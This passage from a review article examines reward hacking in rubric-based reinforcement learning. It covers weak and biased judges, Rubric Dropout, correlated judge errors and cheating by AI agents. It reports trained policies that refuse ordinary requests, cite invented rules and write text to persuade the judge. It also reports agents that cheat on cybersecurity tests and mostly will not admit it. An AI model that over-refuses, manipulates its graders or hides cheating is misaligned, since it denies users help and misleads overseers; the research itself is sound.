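Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the science run, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

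The judges without the rubric were not asked a neutral question either. Their prompt told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance, also penalise extra material. In effect, Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the long rubric with a short one aimed at the faults they suspected. These criteria are reasonable for medical advice, but simply asking which answer is better might have produced a smaller majority than 78.4%.

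In their count of factual claims, a policy's answers to a given prompt that met more of the criteria for including something also tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false showed almost no correlation (−0.01). A judge asked to count errors will therefore mark the longer answers down, while a judge asked about the error rate has no reason to.

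When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the two ways of judging agreed on 58% of prompts, compared with 28% before. The overall rating given without the rubric fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to correctness and to avoiding faults, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics. This difference fits the explanation, although the prompts differed too.

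Gold judges can still benefit from good rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models on the panel above, picked the preferred answer 57.3% of the time without a rubric, 60.4% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.5% with one written by people. Good criteria mattered more than model strength on this test, as GPT-4o-mini with a human rubric scored 73.4%, better than any of the seven models without one.

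Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse answer often looked better because it was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the benefit on ordinary pairs is probably smaller. One request was for code to translate every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the answer to include the fact that this is impossible. A model's rubric checked for particular software libraries instead, and favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

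In *RubricBench*, the rubric catches faults that an open question misses, but the reverse happens in the medical run. Annotators for *RubricBench* worked only from the instruction and wrote most of their rubrics as four to six essential conditions, while the medical rubrics were generated automatically and were mostly long lists of things to mention. Researchers who train on rubrics like the medical ones should have the gold judge both grade against the rubric and answer the open question, because a gold score based on the training rubric cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

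### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues made the test harder by changing the questions and rubrics as well as the judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics from the same collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, or on research questions from ResearchQA. In medicine, the gold score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% and then declined. In science, it fell 22 points after its peak. The proxy score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising in both.

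At step 600, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, could barely distinguish the criteria that answers met from those they did not. On the medical answers, it accepted 87.7% of the criteria for desirable features, while Sonnet accepted 48.7%. If Sonnet's verdicts are correct, GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of the criteria that the answers met, but also 81% of those they did not meet. Its J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was therefore about 0.14 in medicine, and it was about 0.19 in science. GPT-4o-mini rarely rejected criteria that Sonnet accepted, doing so for 2.5% of all criteria in medicine and 0.1% in science.

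Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, and the gold judge always uses the full rubric. A trick that satisfies a single criterion earns nothing on steps that omit that criterion, whereas an answer that is good in many ways scores well on almost any subset. On average, dropping criteria shrinks the differences between answers by a constant factor, which the training algorithm cancels. That leaves added noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage comes from one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

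Dropping half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peaks changed little, so the benefit came mainly from a slower decline. In science the gold score still fell by 16 points. The policy met more of the criteria, but the training judge was barely better at rejecting unmet ones. At step 600 it still accepted 79% of them in medicine and 74% in science. A developer watching only the training reward in medicine would have seen 98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with it.

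Near-duplicate criteria weaken ordinary dropout, because one copy can still reward a trick after another is removed. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, all three copies of a criterion are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. They report that it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in both fields at all three policy sizes.

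The science gains are large enough to be convincing, but the medical gains are less certain because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, whose two runs with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, as noted earlier. The reported gain of 3.0 points over training without dropout comes from the first run, and the second shows no gain. Block Dropout's largest reported advantage over ordinary dropout, 2.8 points, comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, it scored 1.1 points lower.

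Using the same gold judge for every run cancels any bias that shifts all the runs' scores equally when they are compared. An unfair dislike of templated answers would not cancel, because policies trained without dropout wrote more of them, and it would make dropout look more effective than it is.

### Images and a single gold judge

Answers to questions about images are harder to judge, since a text-based check cannot tell whether an answer describes the picture. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rewards from automatic rules to train models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. The gold judge, or "oracle", was Qwen3-VL-235B, which had access to the image, a risk label and a reference answer.

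The simplest rule scored only whether the policy refused or answered. For a risky question, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. For a harmless one, refusing lost 1.5 and answering earned 1.5. Under this rule, a policy maximizes its expected score by refusing whenever it estimates the chance of risk at more than one in three. The rule gave useful and empty answers the same score. A second rule added credit for words shared with the reference answer, and a third for naming objects in the image.

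Yao and colleagues measured the hacking rate, the share of outputs that the gold judge labels as reward hacking. On questions with clear risk labels, it was:

| Policy size (parameters) | Decision only | Plus reference words | Plus image objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

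Larger models hacked less, and so did models whose reward took the reference answer into account. Ambiguous questions raised the hacking rate, which reached 48.1% for the smallest model under the simplest rule. The result for naming objects is less certain. Yao and colleagues conclude that unreliable visual checks are harmful, because the rate rose by 2 to 3 points at every size. With 320 test questions, a difference that large in any one row could easily be chance, and only the consistency across the four rows suggests a real effect.

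They contrast this with questions about charts, where a model judge checked the visual evidence and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The task changed along with the checker, although they present the checker as the only change. Qwen3-VL-235B also checked the evidence during training, which made its verdicts part of the proxy on that task, so it could no longer serve as an independent gold judge.

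The gold judge's results here also depended on what it was asked. Yao and colleagues also had it compare each trained model's output with the output of the model before reinforcement learning, scoring both from 0 to 10. For the largest model under the simplest rule, the judge labelled 18.3% of outputs as hacking but gave 54.9% a lower score than the earlier model's outputs. When training gave credit for reference words, the same model's average score rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of its outputs still scored lower than before. The hacking question lists unnecessary refusals, short stock refusals and overly safe answers as signs of hacking, so it is well suited to detecting the failures that the simplest rule encourages but may miss others.

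To find out whether training had created the failures, Yao and colleagues calculated a newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among outputs that earn more reward than the earlier model's output for the same question. In several settings it exceeded the overall hacking rate, which they take as confirmation that reinforcement learning creates failures. That conclusion is too strong, because the measure can include questions on which the earlier model also failed. If the earlier model gave an unhelpful refusal and the trained model gives a shorter one, the reward rises because the rule penalises length, and the refusal counts as a newly rewarded failure. The side-by-side scores are better evidence that training made the models worse.

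Both kinds of evidence rely on a judge from the same Qwen3-VL family as the policies, and another Qwen model wrote the reference answers. Refusals, however, are easy to count without a judge, and Yao and colleagues did so by matching stock phrases. They found that ambiguous questions raised both the refusal rate and the hacking rate.

### Evidence from outside the gold judge

A gold judge's errors can change as the policy changes, so other evidence is most useful when it does not depend on the same judge or rubric.

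Mahmoud and colleagues scored both medical runs on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, an outside benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores give 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. The decline in the GPT-4o-mini run is small, but it continued over several checkpoints and began within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

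HealthBench's prompts and physician-written rubrics are independent of the training data, but its grader is less independent, because GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as both training judges and one member of the panel. The benchmark also measures the same kind of thing as the training rubric, with three-quarters of its weight on whether a response includes particular content. Its scores therefore support the finding that the policy exploited a weak judge, but they are poorly suited to detecting a policy that exploits the rubric. In the run with GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score rose by about 10 points while the panel, judging without the rubric, came to prefer the starting model.

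**The policy's own probabilities.** The self-internalisation gap requires no judge. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how likely the same policy was to write those answers when it saw only the question:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

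The gap is normally negative because the policy generated the answers with access to the rubric. If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3, and removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less likely. A gap near zero means the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric.

The gap and the gold score had correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four runs. Two curves that both climb and then level off will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap was closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the highest gold score, whereas the proxy score peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs at three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of gold score out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the proxy score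 was highest.

The gap could also shrink because the answers written with the rubric got worse, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade those answers. In medicine, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training and never fell below the untrained model's score of 0.75. That starting score was already about twice the highest score the model reached without the rubric when trained under GPT-4o-mini. Answer length doesn't explain the result either, because answers grew most under GPT-4o-mini, where the gap stopped closing.

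This is good evidence against an explanation based on the panel's tastes, because no panel verdict enters the calculation, but it is not evidence that the rubric is sound. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, as the policy got better at writing the long answers that the panel disliked when it judged without the rubric.

**Inspection of outputs.** Wang and colleagues knew which flaw they had planted in CHERRL, but in an ordinary run somebody has to look for it. Yang and colleagues inspected the outputs and found, besides the templates already mentioned, that in science every late answer from the policy trained without dropout reached the generation length limit. This is the strongest support for the 22-point fall, because anyone can verify it without judging an answer's quality. It also suggests that some of the fall depends on the limit they chose.

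The policy's entropy, which is low when its next word is easy to predict, averaged 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it over steps 300 to 600 in science. This confirms that the answers were more uniform without dropout, but uniform answers are not necessarily bad.

Inspection can also find problems while the gold score is at its highest. Raychev and colleagues examined stories from the checkpoints that their gold judge rated best. In one setting, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others begin the same way, so its verdicts can all be correct even when the collection is poor. Raychev and colleagues also gave 80 pairs of stories from two settings to a different judge. It chose the gold judge's favoured method in only 42 pairs, close to an even split.

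**Human experts.** People can grade a few checkpoints even if they cannot grade a whole run. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the training judge. In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts compared plans from the starting and trained models and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the research goals. Early runs had produced much longer plans, so Goel and colleagues penalised plans that exceeded a strict length limit. The limit may have prevented the kind of padding seen in the medical runs, but the experts did not compare plans from a model trained without it. They also did not grade any intermediate checkpoints, so we cannot tell whether an earlier one would have been better than the trained model.

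## How reliable stronger judges are

A stronger judge can expose a policy that exploits a weaker one only if the same outputs don't fool both judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the stronger judge was fooled too. Researchers at Meta and Yale had GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge, score answers to general user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples, then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the smaller judge and the gold judge both scored each policy's answers to 1,000 unseen prompts.

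Some of the smaller judges learned to give a score straight away. With these judges, at every size, most policies reached the maximum proxy score, while the gold score rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

Other judges learned to write out their reasoning before scoring, by imitating what GPT-OSS-120B had written for the same answers. Policies trained with these judges also approached the maximum proxy score, but this time the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

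### A rising gold score for useless answers

The researchers then read about 100 outputs that one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, produced late in training. The outputs, which would have been useless to a user, followed a single pattern. The policy declined an ordinary request, cited a rule it had made up, and added text meant to persuade the judge that declining was correct.

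The grading instructions already contained rules against manipulating the judge, because policies in a pilot study had tried to do so. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to target the new pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

A second judge, GPT-4.1, did no better. It judged the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the policy won 89.6% of its comparisons, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a similar policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% there and 90.8% in creative writing.

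The trick therefore still worked after the judge, prompts and grading format changed. However, OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so the change of judge was a weaker test than it may seem. Policies that started from Qwen models also did less well on Arena-Hard. The experiment shows that a small policy can learn to fool a much larger gold judge it never trained against, but not that this is common.

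The error formula from earlier shows how the gold score can rise while quality falls sharply. The earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, accepts 0.48 of a policy's outputs when 0.40 are good. If training lowers the good share to 0.05 and the new outputs cut the grader's specificity to 0.10, it accepts 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.90 of them. Its J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is now zero, so it would accept 0.90 of the outputs whatever share were good.

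A researcher who compared only the two curves would have reported a success, because the warning signs in that test are a falling gold score or a widening gap, and here both scores ended near the maximum. Reading the outputs revealed the problem. Counting refusals, as Yao and colleagues did for image questions, would probably have revealed it too, with less effort. The sudden acceleration after hundreds of slow steps was also a reason to check the outputs, although a policy that had learned something useful could produce the same curve.

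### What the training judge learned from the gold judge

The researchers varied the smaller judges' training to find out what made the difference. They measured each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers, using a statistic where 100 means perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
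| The same, given rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8 billion, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Falls |
| 8 billion, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 4 billion, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |

Agreement does not explain the outcome, since the policy's gold score fell under the judge with the highest agreement and rose under the one with the lowest. Only the two judges that had imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning produced policies that kept gaining.

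A likely explanation is that two judges can agree on ordinary answers for different reasons. Such judges make different mistakes when a policy starts to write strange outputs, so a trick that works on the training judge fails on the gold judge and the gold score falls. A training judge that has copied the gold judge's way of reasoning tends to make the same mistakes, so an output that fools it has a good chance of fooling the gold judge too. The imitation gave the training score the gold judge's weaknesses, even though the policy never trained on gold labels.

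The researchers did not measure how often the two judges made the same mistakes, so this remains an inference. The amount of reasoning also mattered. When the judge imitated very short reasoning, about 43 tokens per answer, the gold score fell again. Longer reasoning may have helped the judge imitate more closely. It may also have blocked the simple tricks, leaving only those that work on any judge.

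The gold judge is not an independent check if researchers use it to build the training judge. Gupta and Joshi list how to protect the trusted reference itself from hacking as one of the field's open problems.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of judges protects against a single judge's weaknesses only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

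For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always fail on the same items. The average was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a panel of k is then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, but if the errors are correlated, it divides the variance only by the number of effective votes. As the panel grows, that number approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here, so even a hundred such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones.

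All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the human labellers agreed. This subset leaves out the more ambiguous items, on which a judge may count as wrong for siding with a large minority of labellers. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers to a request, the panel was worth 1.99 votes, and its majority (92.7%) did worse than its best member (95.5%).

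Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce the correlation between them. The correlation averaged 0.39 for models from different developers and about 0.05 higher for models from the same developer. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli cautions that correlations may differ when judges grade open-ended work. But checking an answer against a rubric criterion is fairly close to the task tested, because in both the judge decides whether a text supports a statement. The correlation is probably a better guide to other tasks than the 5.1% figure. It stayed between 0.33 and 0.46 on four tasks, whereas the share of items that every judge gets wrong depends on how hard the items are. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer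 ones may share more or fewer errors.

### Does a unanimous panel give a lower bound?

Mahmoud and colleagues called their exploitation rates lower bounds because they counted only unanimous rejections by the panel. They assumed that the panel almost never unanimously rejects a criterion that the answer meets.

Let m be the true share of new credits that are wrong, a the chance that all three models reject an unmet criterion, and b the chance that all three reject a met one. Then

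measured rate = m · a + (1 − m) · b

The measured rate is below m only if the wrong credits the panel misses, m(1 − a), outnumber the correct credits it rejects, (1 − m)b.

If each model wrongly rejects 10% of met criteria and the models err independently, b is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the claim is safe. In Kohli's data, however, the errors of earlier models from the same three developers were correlated at 0.52, 0.59 and 0.60. A panel of three with that average correlation is equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated errors, b is about 0.05, some fifty times higher.

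Suppose also that the panel unanimously rejects 90% of unmet criteria. The measured rate then equals the true rate when a third of the credits are wrong. If 60% are wrong, the measured rate is 56%, which is below the true rate. If only 12% are wrong, it is about 15%, which is above it. The lower-bound claim is therefore plausible for the runs with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, where the panel rejected 39% to 75% of new credits, but doubtful for the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, where it rejected 15% to 28%.

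Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet. They used macro-F1, which scores a grader separately on the two kinds of criterion and averages the results, with 100 as the maximum:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
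| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Even when its verdicts had to be unanimous, the panel agreed with the experts no better than its best member did. On a different set of answers, each panel model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Because the models agree this closely with one another and clearly less well with the experts, they probably share most of their disagreements with the experts. Some of these disagreements may be the experts' mistakes, since the models agree with the experts about as well as human raters agree with one another.

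Mahmoud and colleagues cite the experts' labels as support for the lower bound, but macro-F1 combines criteria that the panel wrongly rejected with those it wrongly accepted. The share of the panel's unanimous rejections that the experts had marked as met would decide whether the labels support the bound.

The table shows that GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel did. When the two disagree in the runs that used GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the expert labels therefore give little reason to believe the panel over the judge. Much of the steady 15% to 28% exploitation rate in those runs could be disagreement between equally good graders. The finding about GPT-4o-mini is more secure because that judge was measurably worse than the panel, and its exploitation rate rose during training, which a constant error in the panel cannot explain.

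### Length, formatting and examples in the prompt

Some of the mistakes that judges share have known causes. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for twelve biases, starting from pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. To test for length bias, a model rewrote the worse answer to be longer and the better one to be shorter, changing as little else as possible. The team then counted how often a judge that had chosen correctly switched to the worse answer:

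| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | All twelve biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% |

For the better judges, these rates overstate the bias, because some of the switching is random. The edits should only make a judge switch to the worse answer. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times but also from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, and its accuracy fell by about 22 points. The study covers few recent models, so its rates may not apply to the strongest judges now available.

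A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs predicts its bias poorly. Before the edits, two of the reward models in the study each chose the better answer about 83% of the time. After the edits, one switched from right to wrong in 11.4% of cases and the other in 23.3%.

A gold judge's bias toward long answers can hide a decline in quality if answers get longer during training, as they often do and did in the medical runs. The bias then adds more to the gold score at each checkpoint. If answer length stayed the same, the bias would be constant and would not change the direction of the gold curve. To check whether length is inflating the later scores, a researcher can shorten a sample of late answers without changing their content and have the gold judge grade them again.

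A judge's leniency also depends on the examples in its instructions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. Its prompt included four worked examples, each ending in yes or no. They changed the examples while keeping the same 200 answers, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators.

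When three of the four examples ended in yes, the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers in one dataset, while the people accepted 56.5%. In a second dataset, the figures were 83.0% and 63.5%. When three of the four ended in no, the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the people's in both datasets. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so examples ending in yes added to that tendency, while examples ending in no had to overcome it first.

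The evidence for this asymmetry is limited because it comes from one small judge and only one set of examples with each kind of imbalance. The set with three yes verdicts also had a different mix of question types. However, prompts with a single example gave results in the same direction, with higher average scores when the example ended in yes.

Their data also show why researchers should check more than a judge's average. With one balanced set of examples, the judge accepted 55.5% of the first dataset's answers, within a point of the human figure. Yet it was wrong about 82 of the 200 answers, accepting 40 bad ones and rejecting 42 good ones, so its errors nearly cancelled out in the average. Its J was about 0.17, which means its acceptance rate would have moved by only about a sixth of any change in the share of good answers.

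The gold judge's prompt should stay the same for every checkpoint on a gold curve, so that its effect on the judge's leniency stays constant. Changing the prompt's examples partway through could make the curve jump by 20 or 30 points with no change in the policy.

### More convincing mistakes

Even with a fixed prompt, a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. The clearest measurements are in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model then graded solutions from all 15 without seeing the correct answers.

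The stronger the model that wrote a solution, the harder its mistakes were to catch. In the example mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Almost every judge showed the same trend. Differences between the problems are unlikely to explain it, because the comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake. The weaker models' wrong solutions more often contained surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

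Suppose a gold judge accepts 95% of correct answers throughout, but its specificity falls from 0.68 to 0.17 as a policy learns to write more coherently. If half of the policy's answers are correct both before and after, the gold score rises from 0.64 to 0.89 with no improvement in accuracy. The judge's J also drops from 0.63 to 0.12, so a real change in accuracy would move the gold score much less.

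On average, models that solved more problems also graded more accurately, as researchers usually assume. On hard problems, however, greater ability improved grading only a little. In mathematics, the average of sensitivity and specificity levelled off at about 0.65, which corresponds to a J of 0.30. One reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

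GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank when a stronger model had written the solutions, because both judges missed most of the errors. This is a concern for researchers who respond to a more capable policy by using a more capable gold judge.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not successive versions of one policy. Wang's mathematics runs, described earlier, showed similar falls during training, but the judges in those runs supplied the reward. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates for graders come from fixed sets of outputs, so there is little direct evidence of how far a gold judge's specificity falls in practice.

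### Testing a grader on the wrong outputs

A fixed set of outputs can be misleading even if it is large and correctly labelled. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) studies this problem in attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. A developer might notice that the model favours long answers, subtract a penalty for length, and confirm on a test set that its scores no longer rise with length. But the policy then trains on its own answers, which may differ from those in the test set.

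They demonstrated the problem by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with three sizes of length penalty, with four runs for each size. As the penalty increased from zero to its largest value, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

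Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because blocking one way to gain reward pushes the policy towards another. The rise in confidence fits that account, but it is small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have reduced accuracy by leaving the policy less room for reasoning. In either case, a developer who checked only length would have missed the loss of accuracy.

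They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, but different starting policies. In one case, the correction works. In another, it improves quality but also moves the policy towards a second bias. In the other two, quality falls, either because the policy exploits another bias or because the correction removed something useful. The outcomes differ because the starting policy determines which answers are easy to reach. For example, a policy that readily varies how confident it sounds can exploit a reward for confidence that another policy would seldom reach.

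Published methods have the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the comparison that matters when a policy picks its best answer, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of these had a stronger length bias than before. None of 30 published works on removing such biases reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

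According to a second proof, a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing the policies trained with and without the correction. This requires measuring the true quality of both policies' outputs and tracking features other than the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with two or more starting policies. The proof assumes true quality is known, but in practice a researcher has to estimate it with gold labels.

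The proofs concern changes to the training reward, but tests of gold judges have a similar weakness. The experts who checked the panel for Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, with different prompts and rubrics from those in the main experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that this check supports the panel's general competence as a grader but does not test it directly on their trained policies. Those policies had learned to write longer answers, and the experts' labels can't be used to tell whether the panel's error rates stayed the same on these longer answers.

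## Labelling cheating by AI agents

An AI agent works on a task in many steps, running commands, editing files and reading the results until it submits something or runs out of time. An automatic score then decides whether the attempt, called a run, succeeded. The gold labels in earlier sections measured how good an output was, but an agent's label usually records whether it cheated, meaning that it earned its score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Many of these agents are finished products under evaluation rather than policies in training, but in both cases the automatic score is the proxy and the label is the more trusted judgment.

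Researchers label cheating in two ways. A human or model grader can read the transcript of what the agent did and wrote. Hidden tests can also check the result on data or under conditions that the agent never saw.

### What hidden tests and transcripts miss

A hidden test cannot detect cheating that produces a correct answer. In many cybersecurity tests, for example, an agent has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a computer system. A flag copied from a published solution is identical to one the agent found by solving the problem.

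In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited the individual transcripts of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the standard prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a solution. Only 26.1% of the tasks were honest successes. Earlier audits had found much less cheating, with one reporting it in 0.3% of all logs and another in 3.4% of successful runs. The denominators differ, but even as a share of all runs, Kouremetis's rate of cheated passes was about 15%.

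Hidden tests can also be incomplete. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 7.8% of all fixes submitted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, counted as correct although they failed the developers' own tests.

A failed hidden test doesn't show why the result was wrong. In Incident-Arena, agents try to repair broken software systems, and hidden checks then test whether the system keeps working under traffic and after a restart. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues had an outside process re-create a fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. Over 17 runs, the agent reported 11 times that it had fixed the fault, and the checks failed all 11. The transcripts showed that before each report the agent had tried a test write, which happened to succeed just before the fault returned. The agent was overconfident, but it had not seen the repair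 fail. Someone who saw only the test results might have called these reports lies.

Transcripts also have weaknesses. They are long, with an average run in Incident-Arena taking 68 steps and 4 million tokens, and the agent writes part of the record itself, so the account can be wrong. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告*. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case. The institute has researchers review what the models did before it publishes results about their abilities.

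Some tests produce labels that need no interpretation. NIST, the US standards agency, describes work in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution can pass, so any run that passes must have cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases. But an agent may behave differently when it can solve its task honestly, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work.

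### Two judges and a planted shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) combined transcripts with hidden tests. Seven agents received small data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on hidden data. The agent edits a program that predicts a target from 50 numerical features, and it can check the program's public score any number of times.

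In the first task, the rows of data come in groups that share a source, such as one user or device. The target is

target = learnable signal + offset for the source + noise

and the three parts account for 40%, 40% and 20% of its variance. A program that learns only the signal leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. But each row in the public test set shares its source with four training rows. A program that averages those four targets captures the offset as well, and leaves only about 25% unexplained (20% from the test row's own noise and 5% from the noise in the average). The hidden data comes from new sources, so looking up the offset no longer works.

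In the second task, the training data contains planted near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, every label is a coin flip, so no program can truly do better than 50%.

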